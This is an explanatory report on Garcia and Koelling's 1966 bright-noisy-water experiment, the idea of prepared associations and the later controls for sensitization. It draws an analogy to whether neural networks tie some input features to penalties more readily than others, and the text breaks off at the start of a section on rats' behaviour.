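# Prepared Associations: Garcia's Taste-Aversion Experiment and Whether Neural Networks Tie Some Cues to Penalties More Readily Than Others

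## Cues, consequences and the assumption that any pair can be learned

Conditioning is a form of learning in which an animal or person comes to treat one event as a sign of another. For decades, much of the research on it rested on the assumption that the choice of events made little difference, so that an animal that could learn to fear a tone could just as well learn to fear a flavour. In 1966 the American psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats that fell ill after drinking came to avoid the taste of the water, while rats that received electric shocks came to avoid the light and sound that accompanied drinking. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also learn from outcomes, and their developers use penalties to train unwanted behaviour out of them. It is an open question whether a network also ties some features of its situation to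 a penalty more readily than others, and whether the favoured feature depends on the kind of penalty.

### A dinner and its vocabulary

*This Week's Citation Classic* (Seligman, 1980), a one-page memoir of a famous paper, describes an everyday case. One evening in 1966 Martin Seligman, an American psychologist, ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, a favourite dish. About six hours later he began to vomit. He soon found out that a stomach flu was going around and that the sauce was probably not the cause, but it still tasted foul to him thirteen years later.

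Seligman described this episode in the terms of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who founded the study of conditioning. The sauce was the conditioned stimulus, an event whose effect depends on learning. The illness was the unconditioned stimulus, an event that has its effect without any training. This report calls the first a *cue*, meaning a stimulus or feature that comes before an outcome and that a learner can take as a sign of it. It calls the second a *consequence*, meaning the outcome that drives the learning, whether illness, shock or food. Textbooks often use "consequence" more narrowly. Oxford University Press's *Glossary* of learning terms, for example, defines it as something that follows from an action.

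The narrower usage reflects a difference between two procedures. In Pavlov's classical conditioning, food follows the sound of a metronome whatever the dog does. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour, as when a rat presses a lever and a pellet drops. Strictly, *avoidance* is instrumental, because the animal does something that prevents an unpleasant event. Researchers on food aversions use the word more loosely to mean staying away from a cue that once preceded illness or pain. The distinction between the procedures is also less clear for a rat at a drinking spout, because its own licking produces the taste.

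The steak and the white plates at Seligman's dinner preceded his illness by the same six hours as the sauce did, but neither became repellent. Psychologists use the term *cue competition* when several cues occur together and learning about one reduces learning about the others. One form is overshadowing, in which the stronger cue is easier to condition, so the animal learns more about it and less about the weaker one, according to Texas Wesleyan University's *Module 05 Key Terms*. Another is blocking, in which the animal learns little about a new cue because a familiar cue presented with it already predicts the outcome, which is therefore not surprising.

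A single dinner cannot show why Seligman linked his illness to the sauce and not the plates. The sauce may have had the strongest flavour, which would have made it the best cue for anything that happened afterwards. Or flavours may make good cues for illness in particular. To tell these explanations apart, Seligman would have needed another dinner with the same sauce and plates, followed by a misfortune other than illness.

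### Equal associability

The older view, which Domjan (2015) calls general-process learning theory in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, did not allow for a special fit between flavour and illness. Its central claim was that the principles of learning are universal, so an experimenter could discover them in any standard arrangement, such as rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking at keys. The view is appealing because it would let experimenters choose whichever cue and consequence were convenient.

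Pavlov chose to study salivation partly because an assistant could count the drops. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) justified the freedom to choose a reflex by observing that signals can become linked to any inborn reflex. He was nearly as liberal about cues. He wrote that anything in nature that acts on a suitable sense organ could become a conditioned stimulus, but immediately added that this general statement needed restriction. The limits he named concerned how finely the senses can discriminate and how the brain is built to handle combinations of stimuli. They did not include whether a particular cue suits a particular reflex.

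In 1956, the American learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote that nearly every activity of an organism could be conditioned, and that these responses "can be conditioned to any stimulus that the organism can perceive". Macmillan's textbook chapter *Biological Constraints on Conditioning* sets this claim beside Kimble's retraction twenty-five years later, in which he conceded that "half a thousand" scientific reports had proved it wrong.

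Kimble's sentence is about what an animal can learn at all, and leaves open how quickly. In 1970 Seligman attacked a stronger assumption, that any perceptible cue can be tied to any consequence equally well. This is *equal associability*, which *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, a paper on how people acquire fears, calls the equipotentiality principle. If a rat needed fifty trials to link a taste with a shock but only one to link a taste with illness, the result would be consistent with Kimble's claim but would count against equal associability.

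The assumption that any pair can be learned still allowed some pairs to be learned more easily than others. Researchers who knew about overshadowing knew that a loud noise makes a better cue than a faint one, and they could accommodate strong and weak cues, and strong and weak consequences, without giving up common laws of learning. They could not easily accommodate a cue whose strength depended on the consequence that followed it. In *Tilting at the paper mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) recalled that his research on radiation had convinced him that reinforcers, or consequences, have a selective effect on what an animal learns. The idea was unwelcome, and Seligman remembered one major theorist who thought Garcia's findings about as likely as bird droppings in a cuckoo clock.

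### Seligman's scale of preparedness

Seligman's 1970 paper replaced the assumption of equal associability with a continuum. Organisms are *prepared* to associate some events, *unprepared* for others and *contraprepared* for still others. A pair's place on this continuum depends on how much experience the animal needs before it shows the association. A prepared association may take a single pairing, while an unprepared one takes the repeated trials of ordinary laboratory conditioning. For a contraprepared one, many pairings produce little or no learning.

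The abstract in the paper's Spanish translation, *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, places several cases on this scale. Pigeons are prepared to peck a key that is paired with grain, and do so even when pecking doesn't affect whether the grain arrives. Seligman counted two other cases as contraprepared: a cat struggles to learn that licking itself will let it escape, and a dog does not learn to yawn when yawning earns food. Rats are prepared to link tastes with illness but contraprepared to link them with shock.

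The scale ranks pairs of cues and consequences rather than cues alone. The placement of the rats shows this, since the same taste sits near one end or the other depending on what follows it. A *prepared association* is therefore a cue-consequence pair that a learner acquires unusually easily because of its own history, which for an animal means its evolution.

Oxford University Press's definition of preparedness combines a measurement, how easily an animal learns a pair, with an explanation, the animal's evolutionary history. Counting trials can show that a pair is easy to learn, but not that natural selection made it easy, since the animal's own earlier experience might have had the same effect. Inferring the evolutionary history from the ease of learning, and then using that history to explain the ease, is circular. Avoiding this requires independent evidence about where the preference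 comes from.

Ten years after publishing the article, Seligman considered it a failure, even though it had been cited more than 300 times. He had hoped researchers would look for differences between associations across species, habitats and stimuli, but they had mostly cited him and kept studying the similarities.

### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. The network's counterpart of a cue is an *input feature*, a property of the input that can influence the output, such as a colour in a photograph or a word in a message.

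A spam filter with two features is enough to show the mechanism. Let *x*₁ be 1 if an email contains the word "winner" and 0 if it does not, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the sender is unknown. The filter computes a score *ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are its weights. Someone has labelled each training email with the right answer *y*, 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. The error is the gap *y* − *ŷ*. For each weight, the training program works out how a small change would affect the squared error (this is the *gradient*) and then moves the weight a little in the direction that shrinks it:

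Δ*w*ᵢ = η (*y* − *ŷ*) *x*ᵢ

Here Δ*w*ᵢ is the change in a weight, and η is the learning rate, which scales that change. Suppose both weights start at 0, η is 0.1, and a spam email arrives with both features. The score is 0 and the error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.1. If the same email arrives again, the score is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so each weight rises by 0.08. If the two features always appear together, the weights stop growing when they add up to 1, at 0.5 each. If "winner" had appeared alone, its weight would have risen to 1. This is the simplest form of cue competition, and it follows from the arithmetic without anyone having designed it in.

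Large networks have billions of weights in many layers, with earlier layers computing features for later ones, but they still learn by small corrections along a gradient. The source of the correction depends on the kind of training. With labelled data, it comes from the distance between the output and a known right answer. With reward, there is no answer to copy. The network produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes that output more probable if the score was better than usual and less probable if it was worse. A *penalty* is a low or negative evaluation that makes the behaviour behind it less likely. Three out of ten acts as a penalty if the typical attempt scores seven. Training by reward is closer to the rat at the lever than to the dog and the metronome, because the evaluation depends on what the network did.

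Developers usually train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a large and broad body of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text across many documents. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the same model further on narrower data or on rewards, to make it follow instructions or write working code. When fine-tuning begins, the model already has many features and many links among them.

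Seligman described his paper as an attack on the tabula rasa, the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. A pretrained model is not a blank slate either, so pretraining is the natural place to look for a network's equivalent of preparedness. The parallel with evolution is loose, because natural selection works across generations, through which animals survive and breed, whereas pretraining changes the weights of one network by the same kind of update that fine-tuning uses later. This difference helps researchers in one respect, because they can in principle give a second network a different training history and see whether the preference changes.

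### Input channels and feedback channels

A rat tastes the water and sees the light through different *input channels*, the routes by which cues reach it. A network may also have several, such as images, sound and text. A *feedback channel* instead carries an evaluation of the network's behaviour to it during training. For a model that writes software, the evaluation may come from a unit test (a short program that checks whether the code gives the right result), a person's rating, written criticism, or a reward model (a separate network that scores answers, often by predicting what people would prefer).

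Input channels, which carry the cue, are easy to confuse with feedback channels, which carry the consequence, because "the channel matters" could refer to either. A network that learned more from a film's picture than from its soundtrack would show a difference between input channels. If a failed test and a hostile human rating taught a model to avoid different features of the same piece of work, that would show a difference between feedback channels. Written criticism can be either. It is input when a model reads a reviewer's comment before trying again, and feedback when a developer turns the comment into a score or a corrected answer and uses that to update the weights.

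Illness and shock act on different parts of a rat's body, whereas evaluations of a neural network from different sources are often reduced to a single number before they change its weights. If two sources give the same number for the same output at the same point in training, and nothing else differs, the update is the same. If the network learns differently from two sources, the cause must therefore be some other difference between them, such as timing, detail or which outputs get penalised.

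### Two questions for a network

One question is whether networks learn some cues more easily than others, whatever the outcome. Another is whether the easier cue changes with the kind of outcome. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. The invented figures below show how the possible results differ. They measure how strongly a learner has associated cue A or cue B with each of two consequences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

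| Pattern | A with consequence 1 | B with consequence 1 | A with consequence 2 | B with consequence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is easier throughout | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| A is easier throughout, by a varying margin | 95 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| The easier cue changes | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

In the top row, A is the better cue and 1 is the more effective consequence. Laws of learning common to all pairs can explain this. In the middle row, the gap between the cues depends on the consequence, but this may only be because consequence 1 is so effective that both cues score near the top of the scale.

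The bottom row is a *double dissociation*: A beats B for one consequence and B beats A for the other. Domjan explains that this design is strong evidence because the order of the cues reverses, which we wouldn't expect if tastes were simply more noticeable than lights, or illness were simply a stronger consequence than shock. The reversal shows *selective association*, meaning that the cue a learner picks up best depends on which consequence follows. A network would match Garcia's finding only if the answer to the question about changing outcomes were yes. A network that preferred colour to shape under every label and every penalty tried would have a strong bias, but it would not belong in the bottom row.

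## The bright-noisy-water experiment of 1966

### Plastic bottles and sweet water

Early in 1951 John Garcia left graduate school at Berkeley for the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco, where he exposed rats to low doses of radiation and looked for effects. Domjan recounts that Garcia and his colleagues found few, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber. Their water there came in plastic bottles, while in their home cages they drank as usual from glass ones.

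Garcia disliked the taste of coffee from plastic cups, and he guessed that the rats had linked their sickness with a plastic taste in the water. The Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt* reports that he tested this informally by swapping the bottles, and that the rats avoided the plastic ones at home too. So they were not just avoiding the chamber. But the swap could not show that they were avoiding a taste, because plastic bottles also look different from glass ones.

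Sixty years later, Kislal and Blizard tested Garcia's guess in *Conditioned context aversion learning in the laboratory mouse* (2016). They accustomed mice to plastic bottles, then gave them water in glass bottles and injected them with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rodents ill. One group of fifteen mice drank water that had stood in plastic for at least two days before the experimenters poured it into the glass. If an unfamiliar taste had been the cue, these mice would have had no reason to avoid the glass bottles. They avoided the glass bottles after a single pairing, and the experimenters found no reliable difference between these mice and those that had drunk ordinary tap water from the glass.

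Garcia's rats may therefore have learned about the bottle rather than the water. The evidence is indirect because it comes from another species, and the new bottle must have stood out in an otherwise unchanged home cage. But it does show that rodents can link illness with something other than a taste, so any claim that tastes are special has to rest on a comparison between kinds of cue.

Garcia next used a taste that rats would easily notice. Garcia, Kimeldorf and Koelling (1955), in *Conditioned aversion to saccharin resulting from exposure to gamma radiation*, reported that rats came to avoid the sweetener saccharin if they had drunk it while being irradiated. Garcia and two colleagues summarised the work six years later in *The use of ionizing radiation as a motivating stimulus*. During a six-hour session, the rats drank either saccharin solution or tap water while receiving 30 or 57 roentgens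 (a unit of radiation exposure) or a sham treatment with no radiation. Back in their home cages, they could choose between saccharin and plain water. Rats normally much prefer saccharin at the strength used, and every group still did except those that had drunk it during real exposure. Their aversion was stronger after the higher dose and lasted more than four weeks.

Rats that drank tap water instead of saccharin during exposure did not lose their liking for saccharin. Garcia later pointed out that these rats chose saccharin more often as the dose rose, apparently because they had been drinking plain water when they became ill. He had wanted to mention this aversion to water in 1955, but his co-author Donald Kimeldorf talked him out of it, arguing that reviewers would already find it hard to believe that such low doses could cause a saccharin aversion.

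According to the summary, a beam of 54 roentgens aimed at the abdomen reduced the rats' preference for saccharin, while the same dose to the head, chest or pelvis had no appreciable effect. The abdomen's greater sensitivity fits the idea that the rats were reacting to an upset gut, although a dose of 252 roentgens to the other regions also reduced the preference.

### Why licking switched on a lamp

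The 1955 study showed that rats could link a taste with illness, but it tested no other kind of cue. Garcia had an informal comparison from his daily work. Davidson and Riley write in *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* that the rats seldom avoided the compartments where he irradiated them, and that when they did, the avoidance developed more slowly and was less stable than a taste aversion.

This comparison was unfair because a rat tastes the water only when it licks, whereas the walls of a compartment surround it whatever it is doing. The compartment might have been a poor cue for illness because the rat saw it rather than tasted it, or because it had no special connection with drinking.

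Garcia and Koelling removed this difference in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). They connected the drinking spout to an electronic circuit with a small lamp and a clicking relay (an electrical switch). The circuit registered each touch of the rat's tongue, so each lick set off a flash and a click, just as each lick of flavoured water produced a taste. They called the water paired with the flash and click "bright-noisy" and the flavoured water "tasty".

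Because of the wiring, the rats produced the light themselves, just as they produced the taste. If they later avoided the taste but ignored the light, the reason could not be that they had produced only the taste. Domjan considers this and the crossed design the experiment's two best features.

### Illness from x-rays and from lithium chloride

Garcia and Koelling ran four experiments, two with illness as the consequence and two with electric shock, using ten rats in each group. The rats first spent a week getting used to drinking from the spout. Before training, the experimenters measured how much bright-noisy water and how much tasty water the rats drank. During training, the rats experienced the cues with illness or shock in some sessions, and in others drank plain water with no light, clicks or punishment. After training, the experimenters again measured how much the rats drank of each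 kind of water, this time without punishment. A rat that had learned to associate a cue with illness or shock would drink less when that cue was present.

In the x-ray experiment, one group of rats drank water sweetened with a gram of saccharin per litre, and another drank bright-noisy water. Both groups received 54 roentgens in each of three twenty-minute sessions. The sessions were three days apart so that the rats could recover, and the rats drank plain water on the days between.

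The rats in the lithium experiment drank their poison as a salty solution of lithium chloride, and licking it also produced the light and clicks. They had five sessions, also twenty minutes long and three days apart. For the taste test, Garcia and Koelling replaced the lithium chloride with the same concentration of sodium chloride, or table salt, which is harmless and which rats cannot easily tell from lithium chloride. Any difference the rats noticed between the salts would have weakened their reaction to the taste, so the substitution worked against the result the experimenters obtained.

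The experimenters trained each rat with both cues together, then tested the cues separately, with half the group tested on the taste first and the other half on the light and sound. If they had trained separate groups on each cue, the groups might have received different amounts of poison, because each rat controlled its own dose of lithium by how much it drank. They also could not have offered bright-noisy lithium solution without its salty taste. The dose problem did not arise with X-rays, because the machine delivered the same dose however much a rat drank.

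Later summaries often confuse these arrangements. Domjan says that all the rats drank bright-noisy saccharin and that the ill ones received radiation or an injection of lithium. But the lithium was in the water, and Garcia and Koelling specified saccharin as the flavour only for the x-ray experiment. Davidson and Riley say the irradiated rats drank water that was sweet, bright and noisy all at once, but these rats encountered either the sweet taste or the light and sound.

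In the lithium experiment, the light and sound might have failed as cues because the taste overshadowed them. The x-ray experiment used separate groups, so the irradiated rats given bright-noisy water had no added flavour to compete with those cues. If they still failed there, overshadowing by the taste could not be the reason.

### Shock, immediate and delayed

The experiment with immediate shock followed a more conventional schedule. Sessions lasted two minutes, and on each of four days the rats had two sessions with shock and two without. The shock came through the floor two seconds after the first lick and lasted half a second. The experimenters set the current between 0.08 and 0.20 milliamperes, just high enough to interrupt drinking. These rats also experienced taste, light and sound together in training and separately in the tests.

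This experiment differed from the x-ray one in many ways besides the kind of punishment. The shocked rats had shorter sessions and more of them, and their punishment was brief and almost instant, whereas radiation sickness comes on gradually. To address this problem, Garcia and Koelling ran the delayed-shock experiment alongside the lithium one, on the same timetable and with harmless salty water as the flavour. They delayed the shocks in the early sessions and gradually raised the current from 0.05 to 0.30 milliamperes, adjusting the schedule so that each rat's drinking over the twenty minutes would resemble that of a matching rat on lithium.

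This makes the comparison between lithium and delayed shock the most informative among the four experiments. The rats in both experiments tasted salt, saw the same lamp and heard the same relay for the same number of sessions, and the shocks were scheduled to mimic the way poisoned rats slowed their drinking. The main remaining difference was whether the rats felt illness in the gut or pain in the feet.

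### The crossed result

After x-rays or lithium, the rats drank less when the water had the taste, but not when their licks set off the light and clicks. After either kind of shock, they drank less with the light and clicks, but not with the taste. The difference between the two cues in the final tests was statistically significant in each of the four experiments (*p* < 0.01). If the cues had been equally effective, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

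| Consequence | Taste | Light and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Illness (x-rays or lithium chloride) | Rats drank less | No comparable drop |
| Shock (immediate or delayed) | No comparable drop | Rats drank less |

The effects within each row varied in strength. The taste aversion was stronger after x-rays than after lithium, possibly because the irradiated rats received a fixed dose while the others drank less and less of their poison as training went on. Immediate shock worked better than delayed shock, as learning theorists of the time would have predicted. Within each row, however, both experiments showed the same direction of difference between the cues, and the argument depends on that direction.

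Suppose tastes were simply better cues than lights and clicks. Let the taste have a strength of 3, the audiovisual cue 2, illness 4 and shock 1, and let the amount learned be the cue's strength times the penalty's. The taste would then score 12 to the audiovisual cue's 8 when illness follows, and 3 to 2 when shock follows. A stronger shock would not reverse the order. At a shock strength of 10, the taste would still score higher, by 30 to 20.

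The same holds for any rule on which a stronger cue always produces more learning, whatever the consequence. Write *s* for the strength of a cue, *c* for the strength of a consequence and *V*(*s*, *c*) for the resulting aversion, where *V* increases with *s*. The two rows of the table then require:

*V*(*s*_taste, *c*_illness) > *V*(*s*_light, *c*_illness), so *s*_taste > *s*_light

*V*(*s*_light, *c*_shock) > *V*(*s*_taste, *c*_shock), so *s*_light > *s*_taste

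The two conclusions contradict each other. Assuming that one cue or one punishment was stronger overall does not resolve the contradiction, because each row compares two cues under the same punishment. The strength of at least one cue must depend on what follows it, which equal associability does not allow.

The argument assumes that a cue has the same strength in both rows. This is doubtful for the x-ray experiment, because its saccharin could have been a more noticeable taste than the salt in the delayed-shock experiment. Comparing lithium with delayed shock avoids this problem, because those experiments used salty tastes that rats can hardly tell apart. Rats avoided the salty taste more than the light and clicks after being poisoned, but avoided the light and clicks more after being shocked.

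Domjan argues that the table is symmetrical, so the result is as much evidence of something special about lights, sounds and shock as about tastes and illness, though people often take it to show only the latter. If the result reveals a biological constraint on how rats learn to avoid poison, it also reveals one on how they learn fear. This matters because ordinary fear conditioning, with a tone or light before a shock, was one of the standard arrangements in which psychologists had hoped to find laws that held for any pair of events.

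### Two explanations

One of Garcia and Koelling's two speculations about the cause was that a cue and a consequence may be easier to link if they rise and fade in similar ways over time. A click and a shock both start and stop abruptly, while a taste lingers and nausea builds slowly. On this view, the rat needs only a tendency to group events that rise and fade in similar ways, and no special knowledge of food or poison.

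Garcia and Koelling favored an explanation from natural selection. Taste and smell detect what is about to enter the body, so an animal that readily linked them to internal discomfort would have been better at avoiding poison. A sick rat would behave as though it must have eaten something bad, as many people do.

The idea about timing is easier to test, because an experimenter can control the timing and intensity of a shock. The delayed-shock experiment had already partly tested it, and the rats still learned about the light and not the taste. Other researchers later varied the shock's location on the skin and its intensity over time to mimic the way illness affects licking. Garcia reported that these changes did not alter the selective effect. The results are evidence against similar timing as the whole explanation, although a shock to the skin can only roughly imitate the course of an illness.

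These results do not establish the evolutionary explanation, however, because Garcia and Koelling tested ninety-day-old laboratory rats, whose earlier experience of eating and drinking could have given them the same preference.

Garcia and Koelling also suspected that the two kinds of punishment had taught the rats different things. They wrote of "conditioned nausea" to a taste and "conditioned fear" of a light or sound. The amount a rat drinks doesn't distinguish the two, since a frightened rat and a disgusted one both drink less. Garcia later argued that anyone watching the rats could see the difference. A rat that has linked a flavour with illness gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor when it tastes that flavour again. Rats can also learn that a flavour signals shock, but in his view they don't come to dislike the flavour.

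Nearly forty years after the experiment, Garcia wrote in *Conditioned Taste Aversions* that when rats feel pain after a click, they come to fear the spout that clicks, but when they feel sick after something sweet, they find sweetness distasteful wherever they meet it. If he was right, the kind of consequence affects both which cue a rat learns about and how it later treats that cue.

### The same result with food pellets

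The 1966 experiment did not establish that rats fail to link taste with shock. Every shocked rat had been trained with the taste, light and sound together, so the light and clicks might have overshadowed a taste that the rats could have linked with shock if it had been the only cue. If taste overshadowed the light and clicks when the penalty was illness, and they overshadowed taste when it was shock, the effect would still be selective, but it would be a weaker finding than a failure to learn about the taste at all.

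In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) replaced the water with food pellets. The cue was either the pellets' size or their flavour, and the punishment was either illness from x-rays or pain from shock. They trained a separate group of rats on each of the four combinations.

The result had the same crossed form. Rats ate less after flavour was paired with illness, but not after size was. When the punishment was shock, size reduced eating and flavour did not, even though the experimenters had trained flavour without a rival cue. The repeat also showed that the effect did not depend on drinking, or on lamps and relays.

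Garcia and his co-authors concluded that effective learning depends on signals from the cue and the consequence converging in the brain. This proposal concerns the mechanism, while the earlier proposal of natural selection concerned its origin. The feeding experiment did not trace any nerves.

In one respect the pellet study was less well controlled than the original. A rat sees a pellet's size before taking it, but tastes it only once it is in its mouth. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman, whose criticism is quoted in Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream*, used this difference to explain the results for shock without any special affinity between cue and consequence. The shock came as soon as the rat took the food, so the sight of the pellet preceded it by a short interval, which favours conditioning, while the taste came with the shock or even after it. The tests had a similar flaw, because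 a rat could hesitate at the sight of a pellet of the wrong size but had to start eating before it could recognise a flavour.

This is a serious objection to the pellet study, but it applies much less to the bright-noisy-water experiment. The taste, flash and click all began with a lick, and in the immediate-shock experiment the current came two seconds after the first lick. In both training and the test, the rat saw no flash and heard no click until it licked. Each study therefore makes up for a weakness in the other, because the pellets let the experimenters train each cue alone and the wired spout started both cues at the same time.

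Bitterman separately explained the illness groups by suggesting that a taste may last until the sickness begins, while a sight does not. Wiring a lamp to the spout does not rule this out, because the lamp goes dark when the rat stops licking. Testing it requires evidence about how rats learn when illness comes long after a taste has gone.

### How the journals received it

Garcia had published some twenty papers on radiation without a rejection. But according to Gradowski, both *Science* and the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* turned down the 1966 paper. He and Koelling eventually published a shortened version in *Psychonomic Science*, then a little-known journal.

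Garcia described the reviews in his 1981 article, which began as a speech accepting an award from the American Psychological Association. Some reviewers said he had used too many treatments, and others said too few. One complained that nobody knew how x-rays worked as a punishment, and Garcia remarked that this reviewer apparently thought everyone knew how shock worked.

*Science* promptly accepted the pellet study, although it had rejected the earlier paper and Domjan considers the pellet study the less well controlled of the two. Garcia joked that editors are neophobic, or afraid of anything new, and that they get over it after one exposure.

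Gradowski attributes much of the resistance to the way Garcia presented his findings. In 1957 Garcia and Kimeldorf had described the taste aversions they found as consistent with accepted ideas about conditioning, and a leading journal had published the work. In 1966 Garcia stated openly that some consequences do not work equally well with all cues, and the rejections began. The timing supports this explanation, but Garcia had a personal stake in his account, and a reviewer could have had honest doubts about the methods. The psychologist Paul Rozin told Gradowski that William Estes, who edited the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* at the time, later called rejecting Garcia's 1966 papers his biggest mistake as its editor.

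At least one doubt about the methods was reasonable. Neither the 1966 experiment nor the pellet study included rats that became ill or received shocks without the cues, so neither could show how much of the avoidance came from learning to link the cues to the illness or shock, and how much from the direct effects of being ill or shocked.

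## The controls that the first experiment lacked

A rat that has just been ill may refuse a strange flavour even if it never tasted that flavour before the illness. Psychologists call this *sensitization*, in which illness or shock heightens the reaction to a stimulus without any learned link between the two. An experimenter who only watches the rats drink can't tell a sensitized rat from one that has learned to avoid the flavour.

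Experimenters separate the two by adding groups. Suppose a rat's reluctance to drink when a cue is present is the sum of three parts: *b*, its ordinary wariness of the cue; *h*, the extra wariness that illness or shock causes by itself; and *a*, the wariness that comes from learning that the cue precedes the illness or shock. Rats with different histories would then have different sums.

| Treatment before the test | Reluctance in the test |
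|---|---|
| Cue followed by illness or shock | *b* + *h* + *a* |
| Illness or shock without the cue | *b* + *h* |
| Cue without illness or shock | *b* |

The difference between the top two rows is *a*, the learned part. All of Garcia and Koelling's rats belonged in the top row. The researchers could estimate *b* from their measurements before training, but they could not separate *h* from *a*.

### The exchange between Bitterman and Garcia

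Bitterman, who also criticised the timing of the pellet study, attacked the field of taste-aversion research in a 1975 review in *Science*. He and Garcia argued about it in the same journal the following year. In a passage that Garcia later quoted, Bitterman complained that there were "no pseudoconditioning controls". Pseudoconditioning is a reaction to a cue that results from exposure to the consequence alone. Bitterman wrote that illness might have put the rats off saccharin, and shock might have put them off a buzzer, even if neither cue had been paired with its consequence.

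Garcia replied that his 1955 paper had included the groups Bitterman wanted, namely irradiated rats that drank plain water and kept their liking for saccharin. This answers the criticism for only one of the four combinations of cue and consequence. It doesn't show whether shock makes rats wary of lights and sounds, and the crossed result depends equally on that combination. Even for saccharin, the answer is weaker than it looks, because Garcia suspected that these rats had an aversion to water, which would have driven them towards the saccharin and could have hidden some wariness of it.

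Garcia drew a different conclusion from the same rats. He argued that a rat that falls ill without the experimenter's chosen cue still connects its illness with something, so no group is free of learning and "control group" is a misnomer. In 1980 he told an audience of psychologists that he was "sick of pseudoconditioning".

Both men cited an experiment that Domjan and N. E. Wilson published in 1972. Domjan recounts that they obtained the crossed result again and added groups injected with harmless saline. They also presented both kinds of cue passively, so the result did not depend on the rats producing the cues by licking. The saline rats had experienced neither illness nor shock, so they could reveal only *b*, although Domjan thought at the time that the experiment fully answered the criticism.

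### Selective sensitization

Domjan changed his mind after reading a 1976 review by the learning theorists Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland. They suggested that the heightened reaction might be selective, with illness making rats more sensitive to tastes and shock making them more sensitive to lights and sounds. In the notation above, *h* would be large for taste after illness and for light after shock, and small for the other two combinations. The crossed table would then appear even if *a* were zero for all four combinations, meaning that the rats had learned nothing about which cue came before which punishment.

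A double dissociation gives no protection against this, because Rescorla and Holland's proposal does not assume that any cue or consequence is stronger overall.

Domjan had reason to take the proposal seriously. He had already found that sick rats were much warier of new flavours than rats injected with saline, and that the wariness faded as they recovered. He had not studied the other three combinations. He and Van Miller, a doctoral student in his laboratory, tested them in experiments they published in 1981.

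They first let each rat drink from a spout that set off either a noise or a light, until that cue was familiar. After a foot shock, each rat chose between a spout that produced the noise and one that produced the light. The shock made the rats avoid whichever cue was new to them, although neither cue had ever signalled a shock. This effect appeared only when the shock came immediately before the test, and it was gone after a gap of five minutes.

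Illness had a slower effect on reactions to taste. Rats drank less of a new saccharin solution, relative to familiar water, if they had received lithium 35 minutes earlier, but not six hours earlier. Miller and Domjan then compared all four combinations of punishment and cue, using the delay at which each punishment worked. Shock heightened only reactions to light and sound, and illness heightened only reactions to taste.

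Rescorla and Holland were therefore right that illness and shock could have selective effects without any pairing. But these effects fade quickly, which limits what they can explain. The sessions in the 1966 illness experiments were three days apart, so a reaction that disappears within six hours could hardly have carried over between them. It might still have affected the rats within a session, since those that drank lithium solution for twenty minutes may have begun to feel ill while still tasting it.

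Garcia took these findings as support for his position. He argued that an animal able to connect a taste with an illness hours later should also become suspicious of new tastes when it is ill and has no earlier taste to connect with the illness. On this view, selective sensitization and selective association come from the same bias. That may be so, but the two effects differ greatly in how long they last. In one of Garcia's studies, rats first tested a month after the illness showed no apparent weakening of the aversion.

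### One pairing, and both punishments for every conditioned rat

Before 1981, every published demonstration of the crossed result had paired the cue and punishment several times, so an illness on one occasion might have changed which cue a rat noticed on the next. Miller and Domjan ruled this out by pairing the cue and punishment only once, and the crossed result still appeared.

Receiving only one kind of punishment could still have changed how the rats reacted in the test itself. To deal with this, Miller and Domjan used a design that Rescorla and Holland had recommended. Every conditioned rat received both lithium and shock, one after the cue and the other a day later.

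| Group | Day 1: cue | Day 1: what followed | Day 2 | Days 3–5 | Day 6: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Lithium | Shock | Apparatus only | Light or plain water |
| 2 | Light | Shock | Lithium | Apparatus only | Light or plain water |
| 3 | Light | Saline | Saline | Apparatus only | Light or plain water |
| 4 | Saccharin | Lithium | Shock | Apparatus only | Saccharin or plain water |
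| 5 | Saccharin | Shock | Lithium | Apparatus only | Saccharin or plain water |
| 6 | Saccharin | Saline | Saline | Apparatus only | Saccharin or plain water |

The sessions on days 3 to 5 exposed the rats to the apparatus without punishment, so that any fear of the place itself would fade. In the test, each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water. According to Domjan, the rats almost completely avoided the light when shock had followed it, and the saccharin when lithium had followed it. They showed no sign of learning about light paired with lithium or saccharin paired with shock.

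The comparison between groups 1 and 2 is the most informative. Both groups were exposed to the light, illness and shock, and took the same test. They differed only in the order of the punishments, yet only group 2 avoided the light. If some sensitization had lasted until the test, it should have made group 1 more likely to avoid the light, because group 1 had been shocked more recently. The same reasoning applies to groups 4 and 5. Group 5 had been ill more recently but, unlike group 4, kept drinking saccharin.

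The design also addresses the possibility that the light and clicks overshadowed the taste in the 1966 shock experiments. Each of Miller and Domjan's rats had only one of these cues, and a shock still did not make rats avoid the taste. But one pairing is a weak test of whether rats can ever learn to connect a taste with shock. Domjan notes that other researchers have since taught rats this connection under very different conditions, and Garcia thought that rats in such experiments make better use of a flavour's smell than of its taste.

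Miller and Domjan equated exposure to the two punishments in three experiments, and Miller did so in two more. These results indicate that selective sensitization explains very little of the effect, at least for drinking after a single pairing.

### Rats that freeze and rats that gape

Up to this point, all the experiments on selective association had measured learning by how much or how fast the rats drank. A rat might have linked a light with illness but expressed the link in some way other than drinking less. In that case, the selectivity would lie in the rat's behaviour and not in what it had learned.

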